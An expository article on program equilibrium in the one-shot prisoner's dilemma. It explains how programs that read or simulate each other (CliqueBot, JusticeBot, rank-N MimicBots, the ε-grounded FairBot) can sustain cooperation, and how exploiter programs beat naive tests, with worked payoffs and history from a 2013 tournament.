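# Programs that simulate their opponents: cooperation and exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma

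## The prisoner's dilemma between programs that can run each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In one branch of game theory, the players submit computer programs that choose for them, and each program can read or run the other before choosing. Cooperation can then be stable even when the game is played only once, which is impossible in the ordinary game.

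In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use what they call the traditional payoffs. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection gives the higher payoff in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and since the table is symmetric, the same holds for the column player. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency,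 and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write the four payoffs as T, R, P and S (here 5, 3, 1 and 0) and require only that T > R > P > S. T > R and P > S make defection dominant, and R > P means both players would do better if both cooperated.

### Submitting programs instead of moves

In a program game, each player submits a program. A computer runs each program with the other as its input. Each run ends in a move, and the payoff table converts the two moves into points. The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. If the rules allowed only programs like these, the game would be the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

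The dominance argument no longer holds for richer programs, because it compares two moves while holding the opponent's move fixed. A player who swaps one program for another also changes the input to the opponent's program, which may change the opponent's move.

Tennenholtz (2004) named the solution concept for this game in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. It is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose programs. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, because no program earns more than 1 against a DefectBot. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, but the interesting equilibria are the new ones that arise when players submit programs.

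### Cooperation between exact copies

The first new equilibrium uses a very short program, CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's text is identical to mine, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits any other program, the texts differ, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the deviating player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are worse than 3, so the two copies are an equilibrium. CliqueBot is also safe against every other program, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. Tennenholtz traces the trick to John von Neumann's idea, from the early days of computing, that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

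Several people found this program independently. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 in an unpublished article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, called it MIRROR, printed a working listing in BASIC, and added a note just before publication to acknowledge McAfee's earlier result. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, credited both and recast the setting as a game between Turing machines, the standard idealised model of a computer. Tennenholtz then supplied the general theory. Accounts of priority vary a little. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. The more recent name CliqueBot comes from LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via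 Löb's Theorem*.

Howard illustrated the program's advantage with an imaginary tournament of five CliqueBots and five DefectBots, in which every player meets every other once. On the payoffs above, a DefectBot earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot earns 3 in each of four games against its copies and 1 in each of five against the DefectBots, for a total of 17. (Howard used a slightly different table, which gives 9 and 13.)

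Howard answered the objection that two players with the same program are really one player and so face no dilemma. He imagined programs that compare only the subroutine each uses for the prisoner's dilemma. Two such programs could differ in everything else they do and still cooperate. Howard also pointed out that one can write two different programs, each of which cooperates with the other but not with a copy of itself.

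CliqueBot's weakness is that its test is so literal. A CliqueBot with one extra space does the same job in the same way, but its text no longer matches the original's, so the two defect against each other and earn 1 each instead of 3. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on program games, told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that rewording the rule has the same effect. For example, "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" is the same rule in a different order, but it breaks the match. Two people can agree on one text if they talk beforehand, but if they write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, they have almost no chance of producing the same one. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but as LaVictoire and colleagues note, the programmers of any two cooperating programs would still have to anticipate each other explicitly.

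### What program equilibria can achieve

Text comparison can also support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in some program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and individually rational. This is a folk theorem, like the older ones about repeated games. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them with some choice of strategies, including strategies in which each player randomises independently. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the lowest payoff that the others could hold that player to. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, because a player facing certain defection can defect too.

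The proof generalises CliqueBot. All the players submit the same program, which contains an agreed strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, strategies that hold that player to the lowest payoff the others can force on it. The program compares the submitted texts. If they all match, it plays its player's agreed strategy. If one player's text differs, it plays the strategy for punishing that player. In repeated games, the threat of punishment in later rounds deters deviation, whereas here the programs can punish a deviator within a single round.

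The theorem also allows unequal payoffs. Suppose the shared program has the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate with probability one half. The first player's expected payoff is ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, and the second's is ½ × 3 + ½ × 5 = 4. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so this outcome is a program equilibrium, as is mutual defection. The theorem shows which outcomes programs can sustain, but not which one the players will reach. It also relies on the same comparison of program texts, which one extra space can upset.

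### Judging a program by its behaviour

An obvious alternative is to ignore how the opponent's program is written and simulate it, which means running it on a chosen input and observing its move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give two reasons to prefer this. First, a program that relies on simulation treats two opponents alike if they act alike, however their code is spaced or worded. Second, simulation works on opponents whose code is too opaque to analyse, such as a large neural network, where a program that tries to prove facts about its opponent may fail.

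Howard first considered a program that predicts the opponent's move and picks the best reply, but saw at once that the prediction would be useless, since defection is the best reply to either move. Simulation helps only if the program answers cooperation with cooperation, giving up the extra 2 points from defecting, so that the opposing programmer has a reason to write a program that cooperates. The simplest such program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

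A program that tests its opponents' behaviour still does not cooperate with everyone. If it simulates a CliqueBot playing against it, the CliqueBot defects because the program's text differs from its own, so the program defects too. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) lists four designs that avoid text comparison, all of which end in mutual defection with CliqueBot. In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan points out that a CliqueBot and a reworded copy also behave differently, strictly speaking, because each cooperates with a different text. Once some programs in the population react to wording, every program's behaviour depends partly on its wording.

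### Reading the opponent or only running it

Two kinds of game allow simulation. In games with source access, each program receives the full text of its opponent. It can compare that text with another, search it for particular words, look for proofs about it, or run it. Running it requires an interpreter, a program that can carry out the instructions of any program it receives. Rubinstein recalls the classical result that such a universal machine exists. In games with run-only access, a program can run its opponent on an input and see the resulting move, but cannot read its code. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of an AI model that outsiders can query but whose parameters its owner has not released. Source access therefore allows everything that run-only access does, and more. CliqueBot, for instance, cannot exist in a run-only game, because it needs its opponent's text for comparison.

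To simulate how its opponent would play against it, a program needs to give the opponent an input that represents itself. Many versions of the game supply each program with its own text or a reference to itself. In other versions, the program must reconstruct its own text using the technique behind a quine, a program that prints its own source code.

A program can rebuild its own source code from a stored copy of only half of it. It cannot store a complete copy in quotation marks, because it would also have to contain the quotation marks and the instructions for using the copy, making it longer than the copy. Instead, the program has two parts, a set of instructions and a quoted copy of those instructions. The instructions rebuild the whole program by writing out the stored text twice, once as it stands and once in quotation marks.

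Howard's BASIC listing works this way. Its first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 repeat them as stored data, and a last line marks the end. The program compares the opponent's first 18 lines, one at a time, with its own stored lines, and the next 18 with the same stored lines preceded by the word DATA. If every line matches, the opponent is a copy. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that the same can be done in any ordinary programming language, so programs can achieve the same things whether or not they are given their own text. Oesterheld assumes direct access for convenience and notes that quines would give all the same results.

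### Why the simplest simulation never ends

Now let two players each submit the simple rule described above. Call the programs A and B:

```
A(opponent):  run the opponent against A and copy its move
B(opponent):  run the opponent against B and copy its move
```

Against an opponent that ignores its input, A works perfectly. It runs CooperateBot, sees cooperation and cooperates. It runs DefectBot, sees defection and defects. Against B, the following happens:

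1. The game runs A with B as its opponent. A's only instruction is to run B against A.
2. This starts a simulated B, whose only instruction is to run A against B.
3. This starts a second A inside the simulated B, and its only instruction is to run B against A.
4. This starts a second simulated B, which is in exactly the position of the first, two levels further down.

No level can return a move until the level below it does, and there is no lowest level. The game's separate run of B never returns a move for the same reason. On a real machine, both programs run until they exhaust the available memory or time.

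The two rules do not determine an answer, so a faster computer would not help. They require only that A and B make the same move, which both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy. Rubinstein makes this point about the maxim "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", which does not determine what the players do when both follow it. If B is changed to do the opposite of what it observes, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. Van der Hoek and colleagues proposed settling such games by looking for mutually consistent moves, but LaVictoire and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several solutions or none.

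A program also cannot protect itself by checking in advance whether a simulation will finish. Rubinstein gives the standard argument. Suppose some program could always determine whether an opponent, run against it, would halt. An adversary could then write an opponent that computes the program's answer and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if it is "runs forever", so the answer is wrong either way. A program can test for the special case in which its opponent is an exact copy, but this makes it fragile in the same way as CliqueBot.

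The rules of the game have to cover programs that never halt. Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always halt. Howard required an answer within a fixed time, and Rubinstein assigned each player a default move to use if that player's machine produces none. These rules determine the players' payoffs, but they do not make A and B cooperate. To cooperate, the programs themselves have to end the chain of simulations, and their designs differ mainly in how they do this. Some run the opponent against a simpler program in place of themselves, so that the simulated opponent has nothing further to simulate. Others cooperate without simulating, with a small probability at every level, which eventually ends the chain. Still others stop the simulation after a set time. Proof-based programs do not run the opponent and instead search for a proof that it will cooperate.

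## Testing the opponent against a substitute program, and how the test is exploited

JusticeBot ends the chain of simulations by running the opponent against CooperateBot:

```
JusticeBot(opponent):
    run the opponent against CooperateBot
    if the opponent cooperated in that run, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

The first line gives the opponent CooperateBot as input, instead of JusticeBot as in the naive rule, so JusticeBot doesn't need its own text or a quine. More importantly, an opponent that simulates its input now simulates CooperateBot, which returns a move at once. The other two lines copy the opponent's simulated move.

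When two JusticeBots meet, the first runs the second against CooperateBot. The simulated JusticeBot runs CooperateBot against CooperateBot, which cooperates, so both JusticeBots cooperate. The chain ends after two simulations. Program A above, which never returns a move against program B, does return one against JusticeBot. A runs JusticeBot against A, JusticeBot runs A against CooperateBot, and this inner A runs CooperateBot, which cooperates, and returns the same move. JusticeBot fails to halt only if its opponent fails to halt against CooperateBot.

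The trouble is that the simulation shows how the opponent treats CooperateBot, while JusticeBot's payoff depends on how the opponent treats JusticeBot. For many programs the two moves are the same. DefectBot defects both times, and another JusticeBot cooperates both times. But a programmer can easily make them differ:

```
Exploiter(opponent):
    if the opponent is CooperateBot, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
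```

JusticeBot runs Exploiter against CooperateBot, finds that Exploiter cooperates, and so cooperates too. In the actual game, Exploiter's input is JusticeBot, so it defects and earns 5 while JusticeBot earns 0. Two JusticeBots are therefore not a program equilibrium, since either player could go from 3 to 5 by submitting Exploiter instead. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program unexploitable if no opponent ever defects against it while it cooperates. CliqueBot is unexploitable by this definition, but JusticeBot is not.

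People have written such exploiters. In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament for programs that could read each other's source code, and the rules included a JusticeBot as the sample entry. In the discussion under Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), a reader worked out that an entry by a participant, Quinn, cooperated with CooperateBots and defected against every other program. Quinn's entry had the highest average score when another reader reran the tournament 100 times.

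### The price of the exploit

To exploit JusticeBot, a program has to cooperate with CooperateBot, which it could otherwise have exploited. Suppose the field contains c CooperateBots and j JusticeBots. Exploiter earns 3 points from each CooperateBot and 5 from each JusticeBot, or 3c + 5j. DefectBot earns 5 from each CooperateBot but only 1 from each JusticeBot, or 5c + j. Exploiter does better when 4j > 2c, which means more than one JusticeBot for every two CooperateBots. A player who expects other entrants to think about strategy will expect few CooperateBots, and so will expect to give up very few points by cooperating with them.

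A less obvious risk of cooperating with CooperateBot is that an opponent may defect because of it. Before the 2013 tournament, one entrant said they had submitted a JusticeBot but did not publish its code. Another participant joked that the real entry was probably the reverse, a program that defects only if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. Against such a program, an entry that cooperated with CooperateBot but defected against the supposed JusticeBot would get 1 instead of the expected 5, and an entry that cooperated with both would get 0.

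### Why disguising the substitute does not help

As written, Exploiter recognises CooperateBot by comparing texts, so JusticeBot could defend itself by testing opponents against a CooperateBot with unusual wording. Exploiter would not recognise this version and would defect against it, so JusticeBot would defect against Exploiter. A programmer can easily disguise a program by encrypting its text and adding a routine that decrypts and runs it, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. One entrant in Mennen's tournament tested opponents against a disguised DefectBot.

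*A failed solution to open-source game theory* (2026), a forum post from August 2026, gives a reason to think that disguise will not save the test. The post describes a search for a property called niceness, which a program has if it does not try to exploit an opponent that it believes will cooperate. If programs could recognise niceness directly, each could cooperate with nice opponents and defect against the rest, and nobody would need nested simulations. The first attempt at recognising it is JusticeBot under another name, NiceProbeSimulator. The post then gives a few lines of Python that defeat it, here in the notation used above:

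```
AntiNiceProbeSimulator(opponent):
    run the opponent with an empty input and copy its move
    if that run causes an error, defect
```

The empty input is a value that is not a program, so any attempt to run it fails. In a game against JusticeBot, the two programs proceed as follows:

1. JusticeBot runs AntiNiceProbeSimulator against CooperateBot.
2. The simulated AntiNiceProbeSimulator runs CooperateBot with an empty input. CooperateBot ignores its input and cooperates, so AntiNiceProbeSimulator cooperates.
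3. JusticeBot observes this and cooperates.
4. In its own turn, AntiNiceProbeSimulator runs JusticeBot with an empty input. JusticeBot tries to run that input against CooperateBot, which causes an error.
5. AntiNiceProbeSimulator catches the error and defects.

AntiNiceProbeSimulator relies on a difference in the two programs' behaviour, since CooperateBot never uses its input and JusticeBot always does. It does not look at the wording of either program. The post concludes that an opponent can recognise any test against a naive program, meaning one that ignores its input, and that patching this trick would not help.

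JusticeBot could instead use a substitute that runs its input, discards the result and cooperates anyway. An empty input would then cause an error in the substitute too, and AntiNiceProbeSimulator would defect against both the substitute and JusticeBot. But TrollBot, a simple program described by Barasz and colleagues, would still treat them differently. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. The new substitute cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with the substitute and passes JusticeBot's test. JusticeBot itself defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against JusticeBot and earns 5. To remove this difference, the substitute would have to defect against DefectBot, and it would then no longer cooperate unconditionally.

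Barasz and colleagues introduced TrollBot to show that no interesting program can do best against every opponent, because some third program may reward or punish any given behaviour. They add that we should not expect to meet a TrollBot "arising naturally". That may be right for programs that nobody designed to compete, but it is less reassuring in a tournament, since Quinn's entry treats CooperateBot and JusticeBot exactly as TrollBot does.

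### A substitute that behaves like the original

If differences in behaviour reveal the test, the remedy would be a substitute that behaves the same way as the program using it. Barasz and colleagues consider a program with such a substitute, which they call JustBot. It differs from JusticeBot only in its choice of substitute. JustBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with the Löbian FairBot, which cooperates only with opponents that it can prove will cooperate with it. JustBot and FairBot both look for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, so they make the same move against every opponent.

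An exploiter can then distinguish JustBot from FairBot only by their texts. For example, it can cooperate with that exact FairBot and defect against every other program. JustBot proves that the exploiter cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates, and the exploiter defects. Barasz and colleagues also prove that no modal agent can exploit JustBot. Modal agents are programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about the opponent's moves against them and against certain simpler programs, and they treat two opponents alike if those opponents provably behave alike. A substitute that behaves exactly like the original is therefore safe against opponents that respond only to behaviour, but no separate substitute is safe against an opponent that reads its text.

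### An attempt to test the opponent by editing its code

The second attempt in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a program called NiceProbeInspector, edits the opponent's source code instead of testing the opponent against a substitute. Wherever the opponent would run the program it is playing against, NiceProbeInspector inserts the answer "cooperate". It then checks whether the edited code can still defect, and cooperates if the code cannot. The idea is that a nice program defects only after a simulation returns defection, so it will not defect if every simulation returns cooperation. The check is still a kind of proof, but a much easier one, because the edited code no longer refers back to the program that is analysing it.

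In its first form, this fails against a simulated TrollBot, which runs its opponent against DefectBot and cooperates if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. The edit replaces that run with "cooperate", so the code appears to always cooperate. In the real game, NiceProbeInspector defects against DefectBot, so the simulated TrollBot defects against NiceProbeInspector. The post fixes this by replacing only the runs in which the opponent tests its counterpart against the opponent itself. This fix works only if the rules forbid certain ways of writing programs. Otherwise, an opponent could hide the relevant run by giving its counterpart a second name.

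NiceProbeInspector still has two problems. First, it defects against its own copy, because the copy inspects its opponent and never runs it, so the edit has nothing to replace. Treating such inspections as runs would allow a new exploit, in which a program rewrites its opponent's code to always defect and then inspects the result. Second, a program may be willing to cooperate with nice opponents but fail to recognise one, for instance because it runs out of time. NiceProbeInspector would correctly judge such a program to be nice, cooperate with it, and earn 0.

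### Rank-N MimicBots

A different design keeps the substitute but makes it as similar as possible to the original. Before the 2013 tournament, an entrant with the username So8res proposed a family of programs called rank-N MimicBots. Each has a counter, and each tests the opponent against a copy of itself whose counter is one lower:

```
MimicBot of rank N(opponent):
    if N = 0, cooperate
    otherwise, run the opponent against MimicBot of rank N − 1
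    and copy its move
```

Rank 0 is CooperateBot and rank 1 is JusticeBot. Rank 2 tests the opponent against JusticeBot, rank 3 tests it against rank 2, and so on.

Any two MimicBots cooperate, whatever their ranks. Suppose a rank 2 program plays a rank 3 program. In rank 2's turn, the following happens:

1. Rank 2 runs rank 3 against rank 1.
2. The simulated rank 3 runs rank 1 against rank 2.
3. The simulated rank 1 runs rank 2 against rank 0.
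4. The simulated rank 2 runs rank 0 against rank 1. Rank 0 cooperates without simulating anything.

Each program copies the move below it, so cooperation passes up to the top. The counters fall as the chain gets longer, and the number of simulations is at most twice the lower rank plus one. A MimicBot above rank 0 also cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot and CliqueBot.

The program can defect at the top of the chain even though it cooperates at the bottom. If the opponent defects against rank 0, rank 1 detects this and defects. If the opponent responds by defecting against rank 1, rank 2 also defects, and so on up to the top.

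To build the weaker copy, the program uses a variant of the quine described earlier. It stores a template of its own text with gaps for the parts that change, including the counter and the stored template itself. To write the next copy, it fills the first gap with the current counter minus one and the second with a quotation of the template. In the version that circulated before the tournament, odd negative numbers marked the gaps. The instructions that search for these markers are also in the template, so the program would overwrite part of those instructions if they contained a marker. To avoid this, the program finds the marker −3, for example, by checking whether a number plus one equals −2.

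### What happens when an exploiter guesses the rank

An opponent can exploit a rank 10 MimicBot only by cooperating with rank 9 and defecting against rank 10. The opponent's programmer therefore has to guess the rank, and the loss from a wrong guess depends on how the program treats the other ranks. The table shows two strategies for a programmer who guesses rank 10, with the exploiter's payoff first in each cell.

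| MimicBot's actual rank | Exploiter defects against rank 10 and above | Exploiter defects only against rank 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or lower | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 10 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| 11 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| 12 or higher | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the guess is too high, the exploiter never reaches the rank at which it would defect, and both programs cooperate. If the guess is exact, the exploiter earns 5. If the guess is too low, the first exploiter and the MimicBot both defect, because a rank 11 MimicBot runs the exploiter against rank 10, where it defects. The second exploiter does worse against a rank 11 MimicBot. It defects in the simulation and then cooperates in the real game, so it earns 0 and the MimicBot earns 5.

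A MimicBot does not have to hide its counter. So8res at first thought it did, because an exploiter that can read the rank does not have to guess it, but another participant corrected this. If a program receives a MimicBot with a visible rank of 10, it may be in a real game against that MimicBot, or it may be inside a simulation run by a rank 11 MimicBot. The input is identical in both cases, so the program cannot determine whether the game is real and responds the same way in both (or, if it randomises, with the same probabilities). Its response to rank 10 determines its own move if the real opponent has rank 10, and the opponent's move if the real opponent has rank 11.

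Cooper and colleagues likewise point out that, in their own simulation-based programs, each simulated program has information about how many levels lie below it but not how many lie above. They compare this to a repeated game that ends at random, in which no player knows whether the current round is the last.

### Choosing the rank at random

Whether the bet pays depends on how likely each rank is. Let P(n) be the probability that the MimicBot has rank n, and consider a program that cooperates with every rank except n. If the real rank is n, it earns 5 instead of 3. If the real rank is n + 1, it gets 0 instead of 3. At every other rank it earns 3, as before. The average gain from defecting is therefore

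2·P(n) − 3·P(n + 1).

If everyone knows the rank, P(n) is 1, P(n + 1) is 0, and the exploiter gains 2 points. A player who submits JusticeBot and announces it is in this situation. So8res advised entrants to choose the rank with a random number generator, because people asked to think of a random number tend to pick predictable ones.

One suggestion was to add 3 to a random whole number from 0 to 999, which makes each rank from 3 to 1002 equally likely. Defecting against a rank in the middle of the range gains 2/1000 and loses 3/1000, a net loss. But 1002 is the highest possible rank, so no higher MimicBot can be simulating a program that encounters it, and that program can defect without risk. With K equally likely ranks, it gains an average of 2/K points per game, or 0.002 here.

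Few entrants would bother with so small a gain, but it means cooperation is not strictly an equilibrium. If exploiters defect against the highest rank, that rank earns 0 against them, so players have a reason to stop drawing it. The next rank down then becomes the highest, and the argument repeats. The same reasoning undermines cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when everyone knows in advance which round is the last.

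A geometric distribution has no highest rank. The player starts at some lowest rank and, at each rank, either stops with probability s or moves on to the next. Each rank is then less likely than the one before by a constant factor, so P(n + 1) = (1 − s)·P(n). Substituting this into the formula gives an average gain of

P(n)·(3s − 1),

which is positive only if s is greater than 1/3. With a stopping probability of 1/3 or less, defecting against a single rank does not pay, whichever rank the exploiter picks. The ranks need not be large either. If the lowest rank is 1 and s is 1/3, the average rank is 3.

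Defecting against several ranks in a row does not help the exploiter. Suppose it already defects up to rank m − 1 and adds a defection at rank m. At rank m, the MimicBot was already defecting, so the exploiter earns 1 instead of 0. At rank m + 1, the MimicBot now defects, so the exploiter earns 0 instead of 3. The extra defection therefore gains P(m) and loses 3·P(m + 1), which is at least 2·P(m) when s is at most 1/3. An exploiter may earn more than 3 in a particular game, but no pattern of defections does so on average. If both players draw their ranks this way, neither can gain by switching to another program.

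Oesterheld described the same hierarchy to Filan, with CooperateBot at the bottom. He concluded that even a plain CooperateBot may be worth cooperating with, because the program that encounters it may be inside a JusticeBot's simulation. In the formula above, exploiting CooperateBot gains 2·P(0) and loses 3·P(1). The argument depends on someone submitting the hierarchy. Oesterheld thought this unlikely in an ordinary tournament, where an apparent CooperateBot more probably comes from someone who misunderstood the game.

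### A mistake that reveals the real game

The calculation assumes that a MimicBot of rank n in a real game is identical to the copy of rank n that a higher MimicBot puts into its simulations. This holds if the player draws the number first and then submits a program with that number already written in. It can fail if the program draws its own rank when it starts, because the submitted text then includes the instructions for drawing a number, while the copies may contain only the result. An opponent can then detect a real game by checking for those instructions.

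A participant called BloodyShrimp built an entry for the 2013 tournament around this mistake. BloodyShrimp explained in the discussion under Mennen's results that the entry checked whether the opponent's program changed size between the real game and the opponent's simulations. If the size changed, the entry defected, because BloodyShrimp assumed that most such programs would change size only once. Otherwise the entry played as a low-rank MimicBot. In the opponent's simulations, the entry met only the later copies, which no longer changed size, so it cooperated, and this led the opponent to cooperate in the real game.

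BloodyShrimp expected to catch entrants who chose a random rank at the start and left the rank-choosing code out of their copies, but the exploits that succeeded were against simpler programs that tested opponents the way the sample entry did. A JusticeBot differs in size from the CooperateBot it uses for its test, so the same check exposes it.

### Opponents that defect against CooperateBot

After the tournament, a critic raised the more basic objection that a rank-N MimicBot does not really copy what the opponent does to it, because it runs the opponent against a different program. The critic argued that it is therefore only a higher-order JusticeBot. The difference matters against PrudentBot, a proof-based program that cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent both cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot.

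CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. JusticeBot observes this and defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot can prove that JusticeBot will defect, so it defects too. A rank 2 MimicBot runs PrudentBot against JusticeBot, observes defection and defects, and PrudentBot can prove this as well. The same argument applies at each higher rank, so PrudentBot and a MimicBot of any rank above 0 defect against each other and earn 1 each. This happens because they treat CooperateBot differently, even though each would cooperate with a copy of itself and neither would exploit the other.

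So8res had foreseen part of the problem and recommended ranks of 3 or more, to leave room for programs that exploit CooperateBot and JusticeBot. For example, a program might defect against ranks 0 and 1 but cooperate with every higher rank. A rank 3 MimicBot runs it against rank 2, observes cooperation and cooperates, and so does every MimicBot of higher rank. This works only because the program also cooperates with rank 2. But a real rank 2 MimicBot runs the program against rank 1, observes defection and defects, so the program gets 0. PrudentBot would not cooperate with rank 2, because it cooperates only with opponents it can prove will cooperate in return. Raising the rank therefore does not help with PrudentBot.

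The critic contrasted this with another program proposed before the same tournament, now known as the ε-grounded FairBot, which usually simulates the opponent's move against the FairBot itself and copies it. An opponent that analyses the code can see that the FairBot would cooperate if the simulated move were cooperation and would almost always defect if it were defection. A rank-N MimicBot instead uses the opponent's move against rank N − 1, which the opponent can change without changing how it treats rank N.

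## Stopping the regress at random: the ε-grounded FairBot

The ε-grounded FairBot runs the opponent against the FairBot itself, as the naive copying rule does, and not against a weaker substitute. To stop the chain of simulations, it has a small probability ε of cooperating without simulating anything:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε, cooperate
    otherwise, run the opponent against FairBot
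    and copy its move
```

In practice, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates at once if the number is below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two copies, A and B, play each other:

1. The game runs A with B as its opponent. A draws 0.62, so it runs B against A.
2. The simulated B draws 0.35, so it runs A against B.
3. This second A draws 0.04, which is below ε, so it cooperates.
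4. The simulated B copies that move, and the first A copies the simulated B.

The game also runs B separately, with new random numbers, so that chain may have a different length. The length doesn't affect the result, because a chain can end only in cooperation and every earlier program copies the move of the one it simulates. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty.

The random step also settles which move the programs make, which the naive rules leave open. Let x and y be the probabilities that the two FairBots cooperate. Each defects only if it simulates the other and observes defection, so

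1 − x = (1 − ε)(1 − y) and 1 − y = (1 − ε)(1 − x).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = (1 − ε)²(1 − x), which holds only if x = 1. If the programs defected with probability ε instead of cooperating, then by the same argument both would defect with probability 1.

### Why the chain ends, and how long it takes

Each program in the chain ends it with probability ε, so the chain continues past n programs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

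Adding up the probabilities of at least one further call, at least two, and so on gives the average number of calls:

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

With ε at 0.01, a chain makes 99 calls on average. About half of all chains make 68 calls or fewer, and about one in 150 makes 500 or more. A game between two copies involves two such chains, one for each player's move.

The two players do not need to choose the same ε. Oesterheld's 2022 note on the compatibility of these programs allows one ε to be zero, which makes that player's program the naive copying rule. When a naive program plays a FairBot, both still finish because the FairBot eventually ends the chain of simulations.

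The proof does not cover every opponent. If the opponent never returns a move against the FairBot, the FairBot usually never returns one either, so players may need time limits. An opponent that runs several simulations at each level can make the number of calls grow faster than the random stops reduce it. The same problem arises in games with more than two players.

The FairBot does well against the simpler programs described earlier. It always cooperates with JusticeBot and with MimicBots of every rank, and they cooperate with it. It defects with probability 1 − ε against DefectBot, CliqueBot and Exploiter. Exploiter's cooperation with CooperateBot does not help it against the FairBot.

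### From a forum comment to a published theory

A participant called solipsist proposed the program in 2013, in the discussion before Mennen's tournament. Solipsist called it MimicBot, a name it shared with So8res's ranked programs, and asked whether anyone had already written about it, perhaps as "PsychicTitForTatBot". Another participant replied that, as far as they knew, the literature on program equilibrium had not dealt with random strategies.

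So8res liked the program but worried that DefectBots would profit whenever it cooperated immediately. The proposed fix was to make it go through two simulations before it could stop at random. This would protect it from DefectBot but could bring back a weakness of the MimicBots. If the program records in its own text how many compulsory simulations remain, the number is 2 in the real game and lower in every simulation. An opponent that defects when it reads a 2 and cooperates otherwise can then earn 5. The original version has no such number, so every copy has the same text and the same chance of stopping.

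Jessica Taylor later described a similar program called NicerBot. It cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. To find that probability, it queries a reflective oracle instead of running the opponent. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. NicerBot therefore has no chain of simulations to stop, but it still needs ε to rule out mutual defection, as in the equations above.

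In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) gave the version that runs on an ordinary computer its present name and developed the theory behind it. The paper cites Taylor's comment. A reader later pointed out that solipsist's proposal was older.

### When cooperation is the best reply

An opponent of the FairBot, like an opponent of a MimicBot whose rank is fixed in advance, cannot tell the real game from a simulation unless it can measure something like the time or memory already used. It therefore defects against the FairBot with the same probability p in the real game and in every simulation.

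Let q = 1 − ε be the probability that the FairBot runs a simulation. The FairBot defects if it runs the simulation and the simulated opponent defects, which has probability qp. The opponent's simulated move and its real move come from separate random draws, so they are independent. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

3(1 − p)(1 − qp) + 5p(1 − qp) + 1·p·qp = 3 + p(2 − 3q) − qp².

The three terms on the left correspond to mutual cooperation, successful exploitation and mutual defection. The fourth outcome, in which the opponent cooperates and the FairBot defects, gives the opponent a payoff of 0.

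An opponent that always defects has p = 1 and earns 5 − 4q, or 1 + 4ε. This exceeds the 3 points from always cooperating only if ε is greater than 1/2. Occasional defection can beat cooperation at a lower ε. When p is small, the p² term is negligible, so the opponent earns more than 3 points if 2 − 3q is positive, which means ε is greater than 1/3. If ε is 0.4, for example, an opponent that always defects earns only 2.6 points, but one that defects one time in six earns about 3.02.

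Occasional defection raises an opponent's average score at a lower ε than constant defection does, because retaliation takes away fewer points. Defecting against a cooperating FairBot gains 2 points in either case. Retaliation lowers a constant defector's payoff from 5 to 1, a loss of 4. An opponent that rarely defects will usually be cooperating in the real game when the FairBot retaliates for a simulated defection, so its payoff falls from 3 to 0, a loss of 3.

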